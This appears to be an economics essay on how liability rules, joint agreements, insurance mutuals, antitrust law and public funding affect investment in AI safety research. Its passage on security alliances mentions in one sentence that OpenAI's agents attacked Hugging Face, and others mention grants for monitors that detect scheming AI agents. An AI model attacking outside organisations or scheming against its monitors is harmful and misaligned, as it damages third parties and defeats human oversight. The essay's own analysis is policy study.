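The model covers ordinary cost-cutting research, but it also applies to safety research, because strict liability makes damages to outsiders part of the cost of serving a customer. In the model by Endres and colleagues, firms don't compete, so research never hurts a rival, and firms that choose their research jointly do more of it whenever there are spillovers. AI developers do compete, so if they agreed on research budgets but kept their training recipes secret, they might well agree to spend less than each would alone.

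They could avoid this by also agreeing to share their results, which raises σ towards 1. But sharing alone achieves little, because firms that still set their budgets separately would respond by cutting their research.

### Firms that stay out

Suppose only some of the five firms choose their research jointly, with σ at 0.5. Members count one another's savings but ignore the outsiders'. The outsiders stop doing research because they already receive more of it from the members than they would have funded on their own.

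| Firms in the agreement | Research per member ($m) | Net gain per member ($m) | Net gain per outsider ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 166.7 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | 244.9 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 346.4 |
| 4 | 250 | 250 | 447.2 |
| 5 | 300 | 300 | – |

An agreement between two firms leaves both worse off than no agreement. Larger agreements make their members better off, but every firm does better still if the others form one without it. The firms could avoid this problem with an agreement that takes effect only if all five sign, since each would then choose between $300 million and $166.7 million. That might work for five established companies, but it would not bind a sixth founded later.

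Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, recommended that AI companies collaborate on shared research problems. They also listed conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely:

- high trust between companies
- large shared gains from cooperating
- small losses for a company whose cooperation the others don't return
- small gains for a company that takes advantage of the others
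- large shared losses if nobody cooperates

In the five-firm example, the shared gains are large, but so is the temptation to take advantage of the other firms, since the last firm to join gives up almost $150 million. A law that made firms pay for one another's accidents would address the last condition by increasing their shared losses. The American nuclear industry has operated under such a law since 1975.

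### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

In 1975 Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents. The amendment required every other operator to contribute if an accident caused more damage than the responsible plant's insurance covered. Operators pay these contributions, called retrospective premiums, only after an accident.

Trout points out that this did not lead the operators to set up an effective body to police themselves. They did that only after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), inspects plants, does research, collects good practices and gives each operator a report card.

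INPO also has close ties to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. Trout considers the result an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

On this evidence, shared liability did little by itself, but the test was weak. The levy was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, and the law had been in force for only four years. The plant's own insurance covered the damages from Three Mile Island, so the other operators never had to pay.

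Shared reputation probably mattered more. The accident brought a public and regulatory backlash against the whole industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. Trout, quoting Joseph Rees's history of the period, describes the operators as "hostages of each other". Their shared reputation also gave them a reason to hide what went wrong. When the owner of the damaged plant sued the reactor's manufacturer, damning information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did. An industry that fears for its reputation may improve its safety but still suppress accident findings that others could learn from.

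INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but much of its force came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to take away an operator's licence. In one case, INPO leaked damning information about a plant owner to the Commission, and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout cites research arguing that the industry keeps policing itself partly because it always faces the threat of stricter rules.

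The accident set off both the backlash and the regulatory threat, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Trout's comparison of insurers has the same problem. The investor-owned American Nuclear Insurers already covered the operators' liability to outsiders before 1979, and the accident happened anyway. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals are better at solving collective problems, which may be true, but the mutual had the help of INPO and a frightened industry.

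AI developers would also find cooperation harder than the nuclear operators did. In 1979 most operators were utilities with local monopolies, so they could help each other without losing customers. And much of INPO's work is spreading good practice among plants of known design, which is closer to precaution than to basic research.

### Car makers and smog

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association over their joint work on emission controls. In the 1950s the companies had agreed to pool this research and license the resulting patents to one another for free. An economist might recommend the same arrangement to address research spillovers.

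The department alleged that the companies had used pooling to delay progress, by agreeing that none of them would install a new device before the others. According to the complaint, they agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. California then approved devices from independent suppliers, and the car makers found that they could fit their own to 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether pooling had caused the delay.

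The car makers did, however, have an incentive to delay. They did not pay for the harm that smog did, and few buyers would pay extra for a cleaner exhaust. If one company developed a device that worked, regulators might require all of them to install it. A company acting alone might still have developed one to get ahead of its rivals, and an agreement would have removed that possibility.

Developers who pool research do so in their joint interest, so pooling increases safety only if they pay for the harm they cause. Strict liability therefore makes pooling safer for the public as well as more worthwhile for the firms. Under negligence, a group of developers would be somewhat tempted, as the car makers were, to avoid demonstrating a better method, since doing so could raise the due-care standard for all of them. Even under strict liability, this temptation remains for harms that developers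 don't expect to pay for, such as those that courts can't trace or that exceed a developer's assets.

### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. He models this shared residual liability on the American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated by a formula from inputs such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

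Friedman recognises that alignment tools are public goods and therefore hard to profit from. Under his rule, a developer would have a direct stake in its rivals' safety, so he expects developers to agree to develop more of these tools and share them widely, and to monitor one another.

The rule would change nothing in the opening case, where all five developers can pay for their accidents. It matters only for disasters whose damage is more than the responsible firm can pay for, or above some other legal threshold.

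Making firms share all their damages would be worse than doing nothing. Suppose each of the five firms in the example paid a fifth of everyone's accident costs. Each would then gain a fifth of the total benefit of its research and would stop when

(1/5) × (1 + 4 × 0.5) × 10/√T = 1

This gives T = 36, and each firm spends $12 million instead of $33.3 million. Spending falls because each firm gains a stake in its rivals' accidents but loses four-fifths of the stake in its own, and its research helps it more than it helps any rival. Equal sharing would leave research unchanged only if spillovers were complete.

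Friedman's rule does better because it shares only damages that the responsible firm wouldn't have paid anyway. In the earlier variation, where half of every saving went to people whom the firms would not have compensated, each firm spent $8.3 million. Suppose the four other firms now paid that half in equal shares. A firm would still gain nothing from reducing its own unpaid damages, but it would save a quarter of every reduction in a rival's. It would stop when

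(0.5 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/4) × 10/√T = 1

Each firm would then spend $18.8 million, more than twice as much as before but still far below $300 million.

The effect on a joint agreement is much larger. Without the rule, an agreement among all five firms reached only $75 million each. With the rule, the firms bear all of the harm, so the best agreement for them is the full $300 million. Friedman is right that developers would have more reason to share alignment tools, but most of the benefit depends on their agreeing to do so. Even if the law forced every developer to share the damages, a developer could still stay out of the research agreement and use what the others found.

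The formula for dividing the bill could also be a problem. Friedman wants safer firms to pay less, but computing power, model size and revenue measure a developer's size rather than its safety. A developer that halved its risk through research would owe the same share as before, whether or not it gave the method away.

The usual objection to such schemes is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears part of the cost. Friedman mainly answers that rivals would pay only after the responsible firm had spent everything it could, so that firm would have as much to lose as it does now. He adds that moral hazard already exists, because victims bear whatever a bankrupt developer can't pay. Shifting that cost to other developers would place it on companies that can act to reduce it, and they would press a rival harder to be careful the more reckless they expected it to become.

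This is a good answer as long as the responsible firm has to run out of money first. But Friedman also suggests that it might be better to keep some firms alive, such as one close to a major safety breakthrough, and considers thresholds below bankruptcy. Such thresholds would bring back the dilution that cut research to $12 million. He suggests limiting this dilution by treating the other firms' payments as loans or by denying government grants to the firm that caused the disaster. A loan that the firm actually had to repay would largely preserve its incentive.

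The industry as a whole may be judgment-proof for the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and a bill of that size would probably bankrupt every developer that had to share it. Trout doubts that shared liability would be enough to make developers cooperate. He points out that nuclear operators organised themselves only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance.

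### A mutual insurer as a research venture

Trout would therefore have developers pay before a disaster. He proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages them to form a mutual. Developers would own the mutual and elect its board, and it would set safety conditions for all of them.

Such an insurer would have a strong reason to fund research. If a method reduced expected damages at five developers by $20 million each, a mutual that insured all of them would save up to $100 million, the full social return in the opening case. Trout describes compulsory membership as, in effect, "forcing buy-in to a joint venture on safety R&D". It would prevent a developer from leaving the others to pay for the research, which could happen under a voluntary agreement.

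Ordinary competing insurers have much less reason to pay for research, because they face spillovers too. After one insurer has paid to make a client safer, another can offer that client a lower premium. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in reducing losses. He also warns that under negligence a monopoly insurer might avoid research that would raise the standard its clients have to meet, so he prefers to combine the scheme with strict liability.

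A mutual spreads damages across its members, which weakens each member's incentives just as equal sharing did in the five-firm example. To make up for this, the mutual would have to do the shared research itself, inspect its members and charge the riskier ones more. Because it pays damages only up to its policy limits, it would save nothing by preventing losses above those limits.

More importantly, Trout concedes that insurers would not fund "entirely new, speculative techniques" that had no bearing on their policyholders' existing products. He expects more money for controlling untrustworthy agents, testing dangerous capabilities and possibly interpretability. But the mutual would not pay for much of the exploratory work on new, safer designs, which he had singled out as the research most likely to be undersupplied. He still considers public grants essential.

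Trout and colleagues suggest a less demanding version in which insurers jointly fund a body to research risks that many AI agents share, as American insurers do for road safety. Insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. A joint research body for AI would not require a mandate, but insurers would first have to cover enough AI risk to have a reason to reduce it.

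### What AI developers have pooled so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026. Most of them cover testing, security and the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. The members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum has since released a common method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a model's safeguards.

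This is useful work, but little of it is joint research. Companies can agree on how to rate a jailbreak without discovering how to prevent one. Shared standards and threat reports also help members while revealing little that a competitor could use to win customers.

The Frontier Model Forum supports research mainly through a fund for outsiders. Its *AI Safety Fund* page describes a programme of more than $10 million, established in October 2023. The four founding companies paid only part of this, as the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed. By comparison, OpenAI alone gave $7.5 million to the British government's alignment fund.

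The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that the second round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research, for example, received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Most of the projects measure or detect dangerous behaviour, and none of their titles mentions interpretability. The Forum began managing the fund in 2025, after the institute running it announced that it would close. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

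The companies could increase the fund, perhaps with matching public money, but their newest plan is for another standards body. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But FINRA, like INPO, works under a government regulator.

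李's longer account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the planned tasks. The new body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, and approve auditors. It might also run tests itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments. None of these tasks is research into making models safer, though better accident reports would give researchers more to work with.

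A different group of companies has started to pool security tools. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Nvidia and 36 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source AI security tools. Raj notes in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not founding members. The founding members include Hugging Face, Capital One, Siemens and other companies that AI agents could attack. These companies have a direct reason to pay for better defences, whether or not the developers are liable.

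### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law is fairly lenient towards joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition before they can rule it illegal. If the venture has registered with the government and loses in court, it pays ordinary damages instead of the usual triple damages. In December 2024, however, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors and did not replace them at the time.

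AI companies are asking for more freedom than that law gives them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill from July 2026 that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive in court, but suggests writing an exemption into his rule to remove any doubt.

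The legal risk is greatest when competitors agree on standards or release dates, which is close to what the car makers allegedly did. It is much smaller when they jointly fund a laboratory and publish the findings. An exemption could protect shared findings and joint research budgets without allowing developers to agree to withhold a working safety method. But the 1984 act already protects most joint research, and the developers have still pooled very little research, so antitrust law is probably not the main obstacle.

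## Public funding of safety research

AI developers have pooled little research, so a government that wants more of it may have to pay. Under strict liability, the discoverer in the opening case already gains $20 million from its method, so a subsidy only has to make up for the $80 million that goes to its rivals. If the government paid the whole cost, the company would have no reason to turn down a project that cost more than it could save the entire industry.

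### Why liability and subsidies need each other

*A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) identifies two problems in pollution control that Weil later described in AI: companies harm outsiders, and their research benefits others. Making polluters pay raises the return on a cleaner process, but the inventor still collects only part of that return, so the paper recommends a second policy aimed at research.

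Research subsidies without liability have a different weakness, which is that the public may pay for findings that developers don't use. Suppose the state funds all the research behind the training method in the opening case and publishes the result, but using the method adds $5 million a year to each developer's computing costs. Under strict liability, every developer will spend the $5 million because it saves $20 million in damages. Without liability, a developer whose customers don't notice the failures would be spending the money to protect strangers, so it may well ignore the method. Something similar happened in the medical scanner industry, which did not adopt a known way of reducing radiation until accidents led hospitals to ask for it.

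The state could also pay all five developers to use the method, at a total of $25 million a year. But Jaffe and colleagues point out that adoption subsidies go partly to buyers who would have adopted the technology anyway, and that they give nobody a reason to use the harmful product less.

Studies of climate policy support the combination. A Grist column cites several that found a carbon price plus research support more cost-effective than either alone. In one, Carolyn Fischer and Richard Newell compared six policies in a numerical model of the American electricity sector. The research subsidy alone was roughly the most expensive way to cut emissions, and the carbon price was the cheapest.

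Governments can still have reason to fund research before liability law is in place. Jaffe and colleagues were writing when the United States had put off pricing greenhouse gases, and they thought technology policy could still be worth its cost. A government can spend money on research today, whereas companies may not believe its promises about future rules. They also doubted that markets would supply protection against catastrophic climate change even if policy got the expected costs right. Frontier AI developers don't yet face strict liability for catastrophes, so the same reasoning applies to them, as does the warning that research funding is an expensive substitute.

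### Tax credits and grants

With a tax credit, the company chooses the research and the state pays a share of whatever qualifies. Jaffe and colleagues count this as an advantage because firms often know better than officials which technologies will work commercially. That advantage matters less for safety research, whose main benefits go to people outside the firm. A general credit also doesn't require the company to publish anything, so the public could pay for a training recipe that stays secret.

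The tax authority would have to decide what counts as safety research, and companies would have an incentive to stretch the definition. A Chinese programme cut taxes for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), by Zhao Chen and three co-authors, estimates that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending those firms reported. Relabelling would be even easier in AI, where training a model on human preferences is both alignment research and a large part of making a chatbot people will pay for.

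Grants give the funder more control. The British government's Alignment Project, for example, publishes a list of research priorities, and researchers propose projects that fit them. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute, which runs the programme, judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely usefulness and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

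The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows for-profit organisations to apply, and says the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a grantee has reported on its milestones. A funder that pays this way can make publication one of the milestones. The institute says its separate Challenge Fund accepts only universities and non-profits. This restriction largely avoids paying for someone's product, but it also excludes the people with the best access to frontier models.

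### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize lets the funder choose the problem while competitors choose how to solve it. Suppose a government offers $80 million to the discoverer in the opening case if it publishes a method that halves the failures. Success is then worth $100 million to the company, as much as it is worth to the industry. The company will do the research whenever its chance of success multiplied by $100 million exceeds the cost, and the government doesn't need to know what that chance is. Publication also avoids Arrow's paradox, because the government pays for the benefit to users, who don't have to buy information they haven't seen.

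With a prize, the government pays for a result, so it doesn't have to separate safety research from product work. But it must be able to check the result, which is as much of a problem for research into rare catastrophes as it is with licences. If the prize depends on a safety test, competitors may train models just to pass it. Entrants also have to finance their own work, which is easier for Google than for a university laboratory, and several of them may pay for the same research.

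An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at an agreed price, if it meets a specification. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The buyer chooses which need to meet, and the seller earns more as more people use the product. Such a commitment could work for a tool that monitors AI agents, and the contract could require an open licence if the buyer wants others to learn from the tool. A purchase commitment would be a poor way to pay for a general finding about neural networks, because there is nothing to count or deliver.

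Britain now uses both prizes and procurement for AI, though not for alignment. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists a £15 million AI Challenge Prize, initially focused on healthcare, and £80 million of research procurement to help British companies solve problems set by the government.

### Public laboratories

Some research benefits so many others that no firm would find it profitable, even with help. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that the state do this research itself or hire someone to do it, as the US Department of Energy does through national laboratories that universities and companies run for it. A public laboratory has no product to sell, so it is much easier to tell safety research from product work.

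Public funding does not guarantee publication, and a public laboratory that keeps its findings from the industry produces no more spillovers than a secretive company. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the American government's centre for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. There are good reasons to withhold some results, such as instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, but Congress was asking in August why the reports had stopped.

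Public laboratories and grant programmes also compete for the same few researchers. Jaffe and colleagues cite Austan Goolsbee's 1998 finding that higher research spending goes partly into higher wages, because training scientists takes years. Only about 600 people worldwide were doing technical AI safety research full-time in 2025, so a sudden increase in funding could also go partly into higher wages. Funding for training would help, but more slowly.

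### Letting developers direct the public money

Trout offers a different way to choose projects, in which developers contribute their own money and the government adds to it. His 2024 proposal uses quadratic financing, a formula from a 2019 paper by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

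where c₁ is the first developer's contribution and F is the project's total budget. If four developers give $1 million each, the square roots add up to 4, and the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and no public money. The formula treats support from several developers as evidence that the research is useful to all of them.

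It also gives each developer the right incentive. An extra dollar from developer i raises the project's budget by √F/√cᵢ dollars. Let Bᵢ′ be what one more dollar of research is worth to that developer. It keeps giving until

Bᵢ′ × √F/√cᵢ = 1

which means that √cᵢ = Bᵢ′√F. Adding this up over all the developers gives √F on the left and √F times the sum of the Bᵢ′ on the right, so the values must add up to 1. The last dollar of research is then worth exactly a dollar to the developers together, which is the planner's condition if they bear all the harm.

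In the five-firm example, suppose all the research takes place in a shared project that every firm can use in full, so that each saves 20√F. Without matching, the firms would contribute only $100 million in total. With matching, each firm contributes $100 million and the state adds $2 billion, for a budget of $2.5 billion. The state pays 80%, the same share as the subsidy formula gives when σ is 1, but it doesn't have to estimate any firm's savings. Trout would fund the match from the fees developers pay for government disaster insurance. If those fees brought in less than $2 billion, the government would have to scale down the match.

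The fees would also influence which research projects developers support. They depend on a regular survey of experts about the chance of particular disasters, so developers would favor projects they expect to change the experts' estimates. Trout therefore thinks the projects would need little vetting.

Vetting would be hard to avoid if the developers colluded. Trout names collusion and fraud as risks, and both are particularly serious with so few contributors. Suppose five developers each have a project that would help nobody else. Each gives $1 million to each of the five projects, so every project has five contributions and gets $25 million. Each developer has spent $5 million and received $25 million for its own work, and the state has paid a total of $100 million for research with no spillovers.

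Developers could draw large public subsidies by making small contributions to each other's projects. If one developer gives its own project $1 million and four friendly rivals add $10,000 each, their $40,000 brings in $920,000 of public money. Five AI companies could arrange this in a phone call, whereas in a scheme with thousands of contributors somebody might have to recruit strangers. The companies' contributions would also look just like support for a useful project. Trout recommends basic defences, but the government would probably have to judge which projects rivals could use, which is much of the work the mechanism was meant to save.

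### Does public money add to private research?

A subsidy helps only if it leads to research that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Economists have tested whether subsidies do this by comparing firms that narrowly qualified for support with similar firms that didn't.

In *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied a 2008 change in British tax law that raised the asset limit for more generous research tax relief from €43 million to €86 million. Firms just under the new limit did more research and obtained more patents than firms just above it. A 1% fall in the after-tax price of research raised research spending by about 2.6%. Related firms also produced more inventions, which is the benefit a subsidy is meant to produce. The researchers think the spending response was large partly because smaller firms were short of cash.

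Evidence on grants to young firms points the same way. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) used the US Department of Energy's rankings of applicants to a small-business programme. It found that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, and that the effect was stronger for firms with less access to money. But Scott Wallsten's 2000 study of the same federal programme across several agencies found that grants replaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar, even after allowing for agencies' tendency to pick firms that already did a lot of research. The two studies measure different outcomes in different sets of firms, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they give reason not to assume that every grant adds something.

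The effect of subsidies also depends on the size of the firm. Saul Lach found in 2002 that subsidies led small Israeli manufacturers to spend much more of their own money on research but had no statistically significant effect on spending by large ones.

For AI, this is a reason to be sceptical of paying the largest developers. They can usually raise money for research they want to do, so a subsidy would have to work by changing what they want to do. The formal model predicts that it would, because it lowers the price of safety research relative to everything else. In the five-firm example, only 11% of the public money pays for research the firms would have done anyway. That share rises to a third if savings follow a logarithm instead of a square root, and to nearly 100% if developers barely respond to the subsidy.

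A government could pay only for a company's safety research spending above its past level. Companies would then have a reason to keep that spending low before the scheme began and to relabel other work as safety research afterward. Funding universities and non-profits instead would avoid much of this problem, although a developer might cut its own research if outsiders supplied the findings for free.

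Even when public money does add research, the returns are uneven. Jaffe and colleagues describe a National Research Council review of two decades of American energy research, which found that a handful of programmes produced most of the value and justified the cost of the rest. Programmes with many participating firms seemed to do better. The breeder reactor and synthetic fuel programmes of the 1970s were enormously wasteful. Jaffe and colleagues complain that agencies resist measuring their results, and recommend collecting the same data on every project from the start.

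### What governments and foundations spend

Britain launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). By 20 February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropies also contribute.

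The money has gone to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. In February the institute promised another round for the summer, but it later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Research on basic questions takes years, and a scientist deciding whether to enter the field can't rely on a fund that may not reopen.

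The institute's budget is much larger than its grant programme. Mint's *AI oversight* puts it at about £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announced another £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards. Much of this money will pay for testing new models, which can reveal a danger without showing how to remove it.

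The Associated Press reports that the American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology have also given $20 million to a university consortium on trustworthy AI. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes the consortium's latest projects, which include work on drone safety and on how people regain trust after an AI failure. These are reasonable subjects, but they aren't alignment research.

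The US government spends far more on using AI than on making it safe. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion to boost AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes a single set of awards worth almost sixteen times the testing centre's annual budget.

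Philanthropy can now outspend these public programmes. The foundation Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million to one alignment research organisation, Resolution, more than four times the whole Alignment Project fund. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of this depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Resolution hopes for much more philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. That funding would depend on the financial success of the companies whose risks it is meant to reduce.

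All these sums are small compared with what developers spend. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. The Alignment Project's £27 million, spread over 60 projects, would have covered roughly one day of that spending. Public grants therefore can't pay for experiments at the scale on which developers build their models. Most of OpenAI's spending was not on safety, however, and the comparison doesn't show how much safety research would be enough.

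### The one-third proposal

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors proposed a much larger effort, with major technology companies and public funders devoting at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's research spending in the first half of 2025 would have been about $2.2 billion.

The spillover argument doesn't imply this number or any other fixed share. In the five-firm example, the best level of safety research is $300 million per firm, whatever the firm spends on making its models more capable. That would be a quarter of all research at a company that spent $900 million on capabilities, and 3% at one that spent $10 billion. Capabilities research also has spillovers. If rivals benefit equally from both kinds of research, spillovers are a reason to fund more of each, but they don't determine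 the balance between them.

A better case for a high share is that developers who can't cover the damages from the worst disasters will do too little research into preventing them and too much that makes them more likely. How far research should shift toward prevention depends on how likely such disasters are and whether more research would prevent them, and experts disagree widely about both. A share of one third is best understood as a target chosen to make safety a major part of AI research.

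A target of spending one-third on safety is easy to remember but also easy to fake. Bengio and his co-authors estimated that 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, while Strauss and colleagues counted 16% of companies' generative AI papers as work on safety and reliability. The two counts cover different papers, but much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety. A company could get much closer to one-third by reclassifying work on making its chatbot polite as safety research.

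### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also makes AI systems more powerful, so critics of safety funding worry that the public could pay for the danger it wants to reduce. Learning from human preferences is the usual example, because it helped create products that attracted enormous investment.

The worry also applies to current grants. One Alignment Project grant supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. The AI Security Institute says the project will also test whether a change to a standard part of language models speeds up training and improves performance. Predictable training could be very useful for safety, but faster training would help anyone building a larger model, including developers with no interest in safety.

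Strict liability partly answers the objection that public funding for safety research is wasted if developers respond by using their agents more. Suppose a publicly funded method halves an agent's failures per task, and developers then give their agents twice as many tasks. Total harm doesn't change, but developers who must pay for every failure will add tasks only where the value exceeds the harm they still cause, so society gains from the extra tasks. Without liability, developers might add tasks that do more harm than good. The case for combining public funding with strict liability is therefore stronger for research that both makes agents safer and leads developers to use them more.

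Liability doesn't help with disasters too large for a developer to pay for. When a finding makes such disasters more likely, a funder should subtract the added expected harm from the benefit to other developers. If the finding saves them $80 million in damages but adds $30 million of expected harm that nobody will compensate, the funder should provide $50 million of support. If the added harm exceeds $80 million, the funder should provide none. Nobody can estimate these figures precisely, but a funder can ask who would use a result and for what. A tool for detecting deception in a finished model probably adds less to capabilities than a cheaper way to train one.

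Funders can also limit what they pay for. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI-assisted reasoning and on small and medium-sized experiments, but it rules out large training runs. This makes it less able to study problems that appear only in the largest models, but also less likely to build such a model.

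## Legal duties to carry out or disclose safety research

A government that doesn't want to pay for safety research can require companies to do it through a research standard, which is a legal duty to reach a specified level of safety technology or research. This duty is separate from the duty of care in using a system. A research standard costs the state less than a subsidy, but somebody has to choose the level and check that companies reach it. The law can also require developers to disclose what they already know. That is easier to check, but it gives nobody a reason to learn more.

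### How a due-care standard can increase research

Strict liability may be the wrong starting point. Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram (2008) found in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change* that spillovers distort polluters' research less under negligence than under strict liability, if the due-care standard is close enough to the second-best level. Economists usually use "second-best" to mean the best achievable while some other problem, here the spillovers, remains.

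An invented example shows one way a standard could have this effect. Each of five developers can monitor its AI agents lightly for $10 million, which leaves $50 million of harm, or thoroughly for $60 million, which leaves $10 million. A $30 million research project would cut the cost of thorough monitoring to $25 million. Under strict liability, a developer pays $60 million in total if it monitors lightly and $65 million if it does the research and monitors thoroughly. So it skips the research, although the resulting method would save each of its four rivals $25 million.

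Now suppose courts apply negligence and treat thorough monitoring as due care. A developer that does the research spends $55 million and owes no damages. If it skips the research, it pays $60 million whether it monitors thoroughly or monitors lightly and pays damages. It therefore does the research unless it expects a rival to do it first.

The extra incentive arises because a developer that meets the standard no longer pays for the remaining $10 million of harm, which the victims bear instead. The result depends heavily on where courts set that standard. If they accepted light monitoring as due care, a developer would spend $10 million to meet the standard and have no use for the new method, even if the research were free. Under strict liability, it would do the research at any cost below $25 million.

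### A standard for technology as well as care

Endres and colleagues (2012) add a research standard to the due-care standard and call the result "double negligence". A firm avoids paying damages only if it meets set levels of both care and technology. Unlike strict liability, this rule can produce the best outcome even when the government must offer every firm the same subsidy.

In the earlier example of a low-cost and a high-cost researcher, the government knows the two ideal subsidies but not which firm is which. It offers both firms the smaller subsidy and sets both standards at the levels that are best for the low-cost firm. Each firm then compares its costs:

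| Firm | Cost if it meets both standards | Cost if it misses one and pays damages |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost researcher | 105.4 | 215.1 |
| High-cost researcher | 281.9 | 235.2 |

The low-cost firm meets the standards to avoid damages. The high-cost firm prefers to stay liable, and the subsidy is right for that firm, so it behaves as it would under strict liability with an ideal subsidy. Both firms do the best amount of research without telling the government their costs.

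Double negligence would cost the state 2.6 units, compared with about 24.8 under an ideal subsidy for each firm. But it would leave about 116 units of harm from the low-cost firm uncompensated. If that harm included deaths from an AI disaster, voters might not accept the trade-off.

The result is also sensitive to the cost of research. If research costs the weaker firm 4 per unit instead of 5, both firms meet the standards, and the weaker one does far more research than it should. Endres and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, double negligence with the best possible standards is never worse than strict liability. This guarantee doesn't extend to badly set standards. It holds partly because a regulator can set standards that no firm will choose to meet, which leaves every firm liable for all its harm, as under strict liability.

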